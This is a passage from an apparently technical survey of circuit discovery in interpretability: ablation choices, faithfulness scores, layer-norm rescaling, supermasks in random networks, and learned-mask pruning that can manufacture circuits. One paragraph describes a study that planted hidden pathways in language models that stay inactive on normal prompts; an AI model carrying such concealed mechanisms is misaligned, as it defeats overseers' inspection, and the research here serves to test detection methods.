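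Removing u therefore changes the result by 10 or by 0. Zeroing measures how much the network depends on the unit's output as a whole, while averaging measures how much it depends on how that output varies between prompts, which is what interests most circuit researchers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zeros in its main experiments but repeated them with averages because zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a model.

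### Zeros, averages, borrowed values and fitted constants

| Replacement | Value used | What later parts still receive | Distance from normal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the part | Can be very large |
| Mean | Average over a set of reference prompts | Whatever is the same on all those prompts | Usually smaller, but the average may be a value no prompt produces |
| Resampled | Value from a randomly chosen prompt | Information about the wrong prompt | Normal for the part alone, but it may clash with the others |
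| Counterfactual | Value from a matched, altered prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | Usually small, since most of the prompt is unchanged |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Nothing specific to the prompt | Unrestricted |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later parts need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the network treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

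Suppose parts a and b are both 1 on half of the prompts and both −1 on the rest, and the model outputs a × b, which is always 1. Replacing a with its average, 0, gives an output of 0 and a squared error of 1. Replacing a with its value from a random prompt gives the right output half the time. The other half of the time, the output is −1 and the squared error is 4, so the average error is 2. Since 0 is the best constant replacement here, deleting a unavoidably causes an error of 1, and resampling adds another 1 through spoofing.

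Replacing a value with its average can spoof too. Suppose the model outputs a² instead, so the output is again always 1. Resampling a still gives 1 every time, but replacing a with its average, 0, gives an output of 0, because the average is a value that a never takes.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to search for the constant replacement that keeps the model's output closest to the original. The best constant does at least as well as zero, mean or resampled values. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the loss from resampling is an average over the values that might be inserted, at least one of which must do no worse than that average. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual values, because they depend on the prompt and can leak information about it.

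For the median attention head or MLP of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under averaging. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement. The choice of replacement also affected how components ranked by importance. Li and Janson found that the importance scores from counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation, but only 0.590 with those from zero ablation.

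The same held for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Under the older methods, a search could find circuits that were smaller than the hand-found one and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson count this smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, since the people who built the hand-found circuit understood the model thoroughly.

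But the constants were fitted separately for each circuit, and a fitted constant can compensate for missing parts in addition to avoiding spoofing. It can't encode which name to output, since the name changes from prompt to prompt, but it can shift later components into a range where the surviving parts work better. The full model may never have used that range.

Later results for optimal ablation are mixed. In *MIB*, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used edge attribution patching to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement. The gap between the circuits' performance and the full model's, averaged across many circuit sizes, was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. However, they also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits, which favours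 circuits found the same way, and they fitted the constants once per task instead of once per circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce both a model's correct answers and its mistakes. Optimal ablation improved agreement on both for some circuits that complete Python documentation. Large gaps remained on IOI, so a poor choice of replacement constant can't explain all of the mismatch there.

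### The faithfulness score

A circuit's raw score means little without knowing how the model does when everything has been replaced. The usual formula, which Mueller and colleagues adopt, is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a metric such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than total replacement, and 1 means it matches the full model.

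Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model. If replacing every part removes any preference between the names, m(∅) is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. If the replacement values instead come from prompts with the two names swapped, the fully replaced model would prefer the wrong name, perhaps by the same 3.56. Even if the circuit's logit difference stayed at 3.10, its faithfulness would rise to (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or 0.94.

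The score exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the model, which is easy to achieve by leaving out parts that make the right answer less likely. With m(∅) at 0, the ACDC circuits with logit differences above 15 would score more than 3.7. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures. One rewards high scores and is meant for researchers who want to find the parts that help performance. The other measures how far the score is from 1 in either direction, and is the one to use for explaining what a model does.

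*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the formula with mean replacement, and adds a reverse test that replaces the circuit and keeps everything else. The score should be close to 0, the score for replacing everything. This test needs much less computation than Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which covers every subset of the circuit, but it can still reveal that a circuit lacks a backup part. In the two-part model where B supplies whatever A leaves out, replacing either part with zero leaves the output intact, so a circuit made of only one of them fails the reverse test.

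### How much the score depends on the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices behind any such test, including the replacement value, whether to replace whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token position. Of the seven well-known studies it reviews, no two made all six choices the same way.

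They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had gotten their score of 87% by replacing whole heads with averages and keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Replacing edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered it, although the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads. Keeping the circuit's parts intact at every token position also lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which specifies edges at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%.

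Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 88%. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 600%)/2, or 338%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides prompts like the second one. Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually and found a few with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

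Replacement values can also supply an answer. In another task, Pythia-2.8B had to name which of three sports an athlete played. When Miller and colleagues replaced every part with its average value, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, the model was never right, because those values made it favor that other sport.

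Their most informative example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of x's among the tokens so far. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling the edge, or replacing its value with one from another prompt, therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it breaks the program. The edge thus belongs to the circuit only if removal means zeroing. Conmy and colleagues had scored three discovery methods against the circuit defined by zeroing, although all three methods used resampled values or approximated them. None fully recovered that circuit. Edge-based variants of all three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resampling, which indicates that the earlier failure came from the choice of reference circuit.

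So even when the program is known, there is no single correct circuit until someone chooses a replacement. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the parts that determine that a name comes next, and averages if we can take that for granted. The choice of prompts to average over also matters, because averaging over IOI-style prompts preserves the signal that a name comes next, while averaging over ordinary text mostly removes it. Gao and colleagues average over the model's general training text, and report that this gives much more complete circuits than activation patching.

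More recently, Makou and colleagues found even larger effects when they compared two ways of testing circuits that copy tokens. One keeps only the edges the search selected. The other keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected any of them, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In Miller and colleagues' IOI test, however, replacing individual edges gave the higher score, so researchers can't apply a standard correction when comparing results from the two approaches.

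The replacement also affects how often the score ranks the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. When Geng and colleagues pooled the circuits that their four discovery methods had found in ordinary language models, this happened in 18.0% of pairs with resampled values, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. They also used resampled values to check the answers, which gives resampling an advantage. The order of averages and zeros reversed when they compared the hand-found IOI circuit with altered versions of it. The score then ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

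Some researchers treat the replacement as a setting to tune. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried zeros and averages for each model and reported whichever gave the smallest circuits. This gives each model its best result, but only a circuit found with averages can omit everything that stays constant across the reference prompts. If two models end up with different replacements, their circuit sizes aren't quite comparable.

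The choice of replacement matters less when an effect is very large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose worked examples all give sums that are one too high, so that the model learns to add one to its own answer. When certain attention heads were removed, accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values tailored to each prompt. Such a large effect, repeated across all three methods, is much more convincing than a faithfulness score from a single method.

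### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is the rescaling step that can partly hide a head's removal. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the effect on the right token's logit when someone replaces a head in the last layer and nothing else reacts:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

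S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor makes this drop 38% smaller than the head's contribution.

The replacement value also affects the divisor in layer normalisation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 98.75% when they used averages and 100% when they used zeros. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of heads' direct contributions. RMSNorm, a simpler version used in the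 Llama models, has the same effect.

A circuit search removes far more than one head, so the rescaling can be much larger. Say the full model's residual stream contains 10 units of signal pointing towards the right answer and 30 unrelated units at right angles to it. Its length is √(10² + 30²) = 31.6, and after division by that length the signal is 10/31.6 = 0.32. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of each, 1 unit of signal and 3 unrelated units, has a length of 3.16, so its signal after division is 1/3.16 = 0.32, the same as the full model's.

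To prevent this, researchers can freeze the scales by running the full model on the same prompt, recording every divisor and using those divisors in the circuit. The circuit's signal then comes to 1/31.6, or 0.03, which correctly reflects its share. In weight-sparse transformers, freezing the scales makes circuits much larger at the same loss, as expected from this arithmetic. But it doesn't reliably make them better. On a simplified IOI task, freezing helped circuits from a larger model handle new kinds of prompts, but circuits from a smaller model handled them worse. The circuit also depends on the full model for its divisors, so it no longer runs entirely by itself.

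### Deliberate repairs in pruning

Pruning methods include deliberate repairs, unlike layer normalisation, which compensates for removed parts by accident. Reed and Marks note that a node with no remaining input weights has a constant output, so an engineer can delete it after adjusting the biases of the nodes that follow. Deleting a node whose output still varies, and adjusting those biases using its average output, gives exactly the same network as mean ablation. Retraining is a much more extensive repair because it lets every surviving weight change. Optimal Brain Surgeon's weight updates serve the same purpose without a full retraining run.

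Optimal ablation falls between bias correction and retraining. It leaves the weights alone but chooses its constants to minimize the loss, which is close to retraining only the biases. An engineer should accept any of these repairs that improves the network. But a low loss is weaker evidence that a circuit explains the network's behavior the more the repair can be adjusted to reduce it. Observed averages are the same for every circuit, while optimal ablation fits its constants to the circuit being tested, so the fitting may account for some of that circuit's success.

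### Whether borrowed values are realistic

The main argument for resampled and counterfactual values is that each part only takes values it would really produce. Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer them to noise or constants. This is true of each part separately, but the replacement can create combinations of values that never occur on a real prompt. In the a × b example, 1 and −1 are both normal values for a and b, but a and b always have the same value on real prompts.

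Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that combining coordinates from a layer's normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They add that leaving the normal range is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. The danger is that an abnormal state activates a pathway the model never normally uses, and that this pathway happens to give the expected answer.

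Some researchers have measured how far patching moves activations from their original values. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within 10% of theirs. Patching moved activations about as far at the next token position but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence there, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the result.

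An intervention can keep activations close to normal and still work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, but some interventions activated them. On a task about gendered pronouns, measures of distance from the nearest normal activations did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, because those interventions tended to look more normal than the genuine successes.

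In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of abnormal pathways in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found them in about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement, but there they had barred the search from using the direction that carries the information. The low figures suggest that ordinary patching rarely activates abnormal pathways, although the test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

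These results are less reassuring about circuits, because Liu and Chen changed one activation at a time, whereas a circuit test replaces thousands of signals at once. Geng and colleagues reversed 49 of 50 selected errors that had arisen with resampled values by restoring some of the intact model's signals. Across all replacement types, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced inputs was enough to reverse the error in 60 of 100 cases. This typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component, so one badly matched set of borrowed values can determine which circuit looks more faithful.

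## Circuits that selection creates rather than finds

Poor scores and badly matched replacement values can make a circuit search miss what a model does. A search with enough parts to choose from may also put together a combination that performs the task in a way the full model never does. Untrained networks show this most clearly, because they contain no learned computation to find.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

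In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained copies of small, randomly initialized image classifiers and noted which weights ended up large without changing sign. In each untrained original, they kept those weights at their random values and set the others to zero. The best of these masked networks classified 80% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues called a mask like this a supermask.

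Zhou and colleagues explained this by arguing that masking is itself a kind of training. If a weight starts at 0.4 and training would shrink it to 0.05, setting it to zero brings it close to its trained value. To support this, they ran a second experiment in which they pruned networks and retrained the surviving weights. Freezing the pruned weights at zero usually worked better than freezing them at their starting values. In heavily pruned networks, zeroing only the weights that training had moved towards zero worked better still.

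The first supermasks relied on a trained copy of the network. Zhou and colleagues then learned the mask by gradient descent instead, leaving the weights random. They rescaled the surviving weights in each layer to compensate for the removed ones. The table compares the accuracy of these networks with that of fully trained ones. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Network and images | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights |
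|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their algorithm gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent changes only the scores, including those of weights that are currently off, so those weights can come back. In a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the algorithm kept 20.6 million of 69 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy. This matches a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, but is below the 78.1% reached by training the whole Wide ResNet-50.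 The weights in the 73.3% run had random signs but equal sizes within each layer. With sizes drawn from a normal distribution, accuracy fell to 68.0%.

Two of the smaller experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that the accuracy comes from having many subnetworks to choose from. On CIFAR-10, the masked networks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible subnetworks is largest when about half the weights are kept. Accuracy also rose when they made the random network wider but held the number of surviving weights constant.

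The same method can be applied to language models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model from a single random layer, applying a different mask to the same weights for each successive layer. It scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, on a standard benchmark. With word embeddings taken from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of what a small trained transformer achieved. The embeddings clearly account for some of that score, but the rest of the network consisted of random weights selected by the masks.

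### Why random networks contain good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues explain their result by the large number of subnetworks. Let q be the chance that a given subnetwork comes close enough to a good trained network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them does is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a billion, a network with only 40 removable parts has about 1.1 trillion subnetworks, and about 1,100 of them should be close enough. The argument is only a heuristic, because the formula assumes that the subnetworks' chances are independent, and they aren't, since subnetworks share most of their weights.

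*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any given smaller network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it with no training. For example, if the smaller network needs a connection of strength 0.37 and the random one has 20 parallel routes of random strengths, there are more than a million ways to choose which routes to keep. Each choice gives its own total strength, and one of these totals will almost certainly be very close to 0.37.

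The result is weaker when pruning can remove only whole neurons. For two-layer networks, *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* shows that neuron pruning can approximate any network that has the same first-layer weights and whose second-layer weights are limited in size. Each surviving neuron responds to the same inputs as before, and pruning changes only how the neurons' outputs add up. Most circuit searches remove heads, neurons or edges, so they have less freedom than a search over individual weights.

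The original lottery ticket hypothesis is a different claim, despite the title of that paper. Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy after being trained alone from its original starting weights. The subnetwork need not do anything useful before training. The starting weights matter a great deal. On handwritten digits, these subnetworks kept their accuracy until only 2.9% of the weights were left, but with new random starting weights, their accuracy began to fall when 21.1% were left. Zhou and colleagues later found that new starting weights work well if each has the same sign as the weight it replaces.

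The lottery ticket hypothesis is therefore about which small networks are easy to train. The supermask results are more relevant to circuit discovery, which also normally selects parts of a network without changing the weights.

### What random subnetworks imply for circuits

Critics of circuit discovery have argued that keeping the parts of a network that help with a task and discarding the rest is just a form of compression. A random network compressed this way performs the task only in a trivial sense. By the same reasoning, a subnetwork of a trained model may do something on its own that it doesn't do inside the model.

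One version of the argument added that such subnetworks shouldn't be expected to generalise. This drew the fair objection that Ramanujan and colleagues' best subnetwork matched a trained network's accuracy on images they had not used to choose the mask. The critics replied that the subnetworks may well generalise, but that finding them is a way of training a network and has nothing to do with interpreting one. This narrower version seems logically right. It is also more worrying for circuit research, because it means that a circuit can perform well on fresh prompts even if the search created it.

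Supporters of circuit research reply, correctly, that finding a useful subnetwork in a random network doesn't make every subnetwork of a trained one an accident. Training gives a model real mechanisms, and a search may well find them first because they are the easiest way to do the task. But a researcher can't tell from a circuit's performance alone whether the search found one of these mechanisms or created the circuit through selection.

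The risk depends partly on how many circuits the search can choose from. That number can be huge even for a circuit with a few dozen parts, although Ramanujan and colleagues kept millions of weights. There are about 2^291 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, but only 2^10 ways to sort ten names into two groups. Most of the 2^291 selections would compute nothing useful, and they are far from independent, but the search succeeds if any one of them sorts the names correctly.

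A trained model also contains many parts from which a search can build a behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose that on men's names one part adds 3 to the logit for the word "is" and another subtracts 3, while on women's names both parts output 0. The two parts cancel, so the full model has no tendency to predict "is" after a man's name. A circuit with just the first part does have that tendency, but only because the search removed the second.

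### Learning a mask

Methods that learn a mask are the closest relatives of the supermask experiments. Edge Pruning, which HAP uses for its second stage, is a good example. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, keep the model's weights fixed and train one switch for each edge. Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, so the switches begin as adjustable gates:

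1. Give each edge a gate z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets z times the normal signal plus (1 − z) times the signal from an altered prompt.
2. Run the gated model and adjust the gates to bring its predictions closer to the full model's, as measured by KL divergence.
3. Add a penalty for removing less than a target share of the edges, and raise the target as the search continues.
4. Round each gate to 0 or 1, and test the resulting circuit.

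Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 can change the signal they pass. If two edges carry the same signal and both gates are at 0.5, together they deliver the right amount. Rounding both up doubles it, and rounding both down removes it. Edge Pruning reduces this problem by drawing each gate's value at random around a learned setting. It then stretches the range from 0–1 to −0.1–1.1 and clips the result to 0–1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Many gates are therefore already fully open or fully closed during the search, so the final rounding changes less.

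Unlike a one-shot ranking, this search evaluates each edge while many others are partly or fully off, so it can account for interactions between edges. But redundancy is still a problem. In the earlier example where the output includes max(a, b) and both parts equal 1, only the part with the more open gate affects the output. The search keeps that gate open, and the penalty closes the other. Small random differences at the start determine which part is kept.

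Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on prompts they had kept out of the search, which they say earlier work had not done. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, they compared three methods at the same circuit size, with 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges removed:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 |

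For comparison, choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of about 0.69. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning lowered its divergence to 0.20. It also found a circuit that was as faithful as one of ACDC's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. These are large gains in behavioural faithfulness, but they are measured by KL divergence, which the search also minimises. Testing on new prompts shows that the mask hasn't merely memorised its examples, but it is weaker evidence about whether the full model uses the same mechanism.

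The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, against 82% for the full model. Although these accuracies are similar, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the prompts.

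That search had enough freedom to memorise the training answers. Specifying 1,041 edges out of 3.87 million takes nearly 14,000 bits, while the True-or-False answers to the 3,840 training expressions contain at most 3,840 bits. The circuit's accuracy on new expressions makes memorisation unlikely, but the random networks show that training a mask can produce a general rule that the full network never used.

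### Evidence that learned masks find real structure

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared each edge's effect on the circuit with its effect on the full model. They removed the circuit's edges one at a time, first from the circuit and then from the intact model, and recorded how much the predictions changed. In the four circuits they examined, each for a different task, edges that mattered more in the model also mattered more in the circuit, and the relationship was close to linear. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the search did not directly optimize for this relationship.

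Some edges mattered only in the circuit, although their effects were smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuit may lack backup parts that compensate when these edges are removed from the full model. The same pattern would appear if a part had a new role in the circuit. The comparison also measures only how much an edge matters, so it would miss an edge that matters equally in both networks but has a different function in each.

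Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. One runs the earlier program for the share of x's, and the other reverses a list. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used a different mask-learning method to recover every neuron in four compiled programs. So learned masks can find a real circuit when one exists. But a compiled transformer contains little besides its program, which leaves the search few other components from which to build an alternative. Bhaskar and colleagues also had trouble setting the penalty strength for the list-reversing program until they lengthened the search. In an ordinary language model, the true circuit is unknown, so researchers can't check such settings against it.

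Mondorf and colleagues' results on an ordinarily trained model are more informative. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten string operations, such as copying, repeating and reversing. Then they learned a separate mask for each operation and tested each circuit on operations it had not been selected for.

The circuit for repeating a string was right on 86% of repeating prompts and 90% of copying prompts. The two kinds of prompt differ only in the word that names the operation, so the circuit's output must still have depended on that word. Every prompt used to find the circuit asked for repetition, so the search didn't select for this ability. Most likely, the circuit kept part of a mechanism that exists in the full model. Some other circuits also worked on operations they weren't selected for. The circuit for joining two strings in reverse order, for example,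 scored 73% on its own operation, 64% on joining them in their original order and 88% on deleting the second string. Other circuits were narrower. The copying circuit scored 99% on copying and 0% on repeating, and the reversing circuit failed at almost everything except reversing.

### DiscoGP and the test of removing the circuit

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for edges and for individual weights. It needs no separate rounding step at the end because each gate is already 0 or 1 on the forward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient as if the gate could vary smoothly.

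Its training loss has three terms. The faithfulness term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer. The completeness term runs everything outside the circuit and rewards it for giving the possible answers equal probability. The sparsity term rewards closing gates. Yu and colleagues replace the removed signals with zeros, arguing that values from altered prompts leave too much of the original signal in place. In IOI, the original signal on an edge and its replacement from an altered prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

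These are their results for IOI in GPT-2 small, where guessing between the two names gives 50%:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head ranking | 71.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 57.8% |
| Subnetwork Probing | 1.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
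| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 1.8% | 2.0% | 100% | 49.2% |

DiscoGP's circuits are both small and accurate. The comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage, because its search replaced removed components with values from other inputs, while the test replaced them with zeros. Yu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that earlier IOI circuits aren't faithful, but part of the gap may only reflect this change in replacement values.

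The removal results in the last column are more puzzling, because the model fell close to chance whichever circuit Yu and colleagues removed, even ACDC's, which couldn't do the task by itself. Zeroing even a few per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small may be enough to make it fail this task, so passing the removal test is weak evidence that a circuit contains the mechanism. The evidence is weaker still for DiscoGP, because its completeness term trains the mask to pass the test.

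Masking individual weights also makes the search much more like a search for a supermask. A good control would run the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small. If the search found an equally small and accurate circuit there, the original circuit's accuracy would not be evidence of what GPT-2 had learned. If the search needed a much larger circuit or failed, the difference would measure how much training had contributed.

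### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse transformers ought to be a favourable case for learned masks. Gao and colleagues trained theirs with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, which limits how widely a computation can spread across the model. Their nodes are very small: a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

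They learn a mask over these nodes and replace each removed node's value with its average. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Learned masks also gave far smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by a gradient-based score.

Much of this success comes from extensive search. For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings, and they report that the early results were poor and the later ones dramatically better. After choosing the nodes, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to improve its loss, a step they weren't sure was principled. These steps are useful in engineering, but when a circuit is meant as an explanation, each additional attempt to lower the loss is another chance to find one that does well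 for the wrong reason.

Gao and colleagues thought this risk was small. They argued that pushing activations outside their normal range should harm performance much more often than it helps, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search tries many circuits and keeps the best, so it will select the rare ones whose performance improves when activations leave their normal range.

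### A nonsense task

A replication in early 2026 tested this directly. The researcher trained weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. The sparse models again gave smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, but only some of the sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

In one task, the model had to continue prompts of the form "when Rita went outside," with the right pronoun, "he" or "she". The prompts used ten names, five for each gender. The researcher then changed the correct answers, so that the circuit had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible text continues this way, so the model is unlikely to have learned the rule.

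Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time. The original model's weights were unchanged, so the new behaviour came entirely from the choice of nodes to delete.

The normal pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. The search finds a circuit more easily for something the model does than for something it doesn't. The search probably also reused a real signal for the name's gender in the nonsense circuit and created only the link from that signal to the two words. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and a researcher who found one that size for a plausible task couldn't tell from its size and loss that the model doesn't work that way.

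### Missing attention and changed roles

The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name, as expected of a head that helps choose a pronoun. The pronoun circuit included this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so in the circuit the head attended evenly to the whole prompt.

The circuit could still do the task because it kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose the prompt has eight tokens and the value is 4 at the name and 0 elsewhere. Attention focused on the name delivers 4, and attention spread evenly over the prompt delivers 4/8 = 0.5. The signal is weaker but still points to the right pronoun, and the model's normalisation can amplify it. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the head averages over the sentence,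 when in the full model it picks out the name.

Other nodes changed their roles. The researcher compared their activations in the pruned and original models and described three cases:

| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | The same node in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified IOI | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Simplified IOI | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
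| Question or statement | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Doesn't separate questions from statements |

The first case is the mildest, because men's names give a higher activation than women's in both networks and later parts could still use the difference. In the other two, the node has a role in the circuit that it doesn't have in the model. Calling the third node a question detector would be correct for the circuit but wrong for the model, so the explanation would not be mechanistically faithful.

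### The pronoun shortcut

The simplified IOI task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people had different genders in every pruning prompt, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. The shortcut based on the second name is always wrong when both people have the same gender.

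The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying mainly on the shortcut. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits had kept the shortcut but lost the rule that the model mostly uses, so they gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

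The search may not have created the shortcut entirely. The model does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, as it would if it used the second name a little. In that case, pruning turned a minor influence into the whole explanation. Either way, the circuit's loss on the pruning prompts did not reveal the shortcut, and repeating the search with a different random seed could produce a circuit with the opposite behaviour.

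Other circuits in Gao and colleagues' paper may not have the same faults. The replication mostly replaced removed nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. All 100 runs also used the same settings, so an unlucky choice could have affected many of them.

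A check for missing parts was inconclusive. The researcher ranked the original model's nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed, and found that the circuits contained few of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and had no clear meaning. They may only keep activations in their normal range, which a constant could also do, so it is debatable whether an explanation of how the model handles pronouns should include them.

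### Checking a circuit against the full model

Gao and colleagues measured the loss of their circuits and also removed each circuit from the model, which made performance on the task collapse. This shows that the model's performance depends on those nodes, but the nodes could still play a different role in the model than in the circuit.

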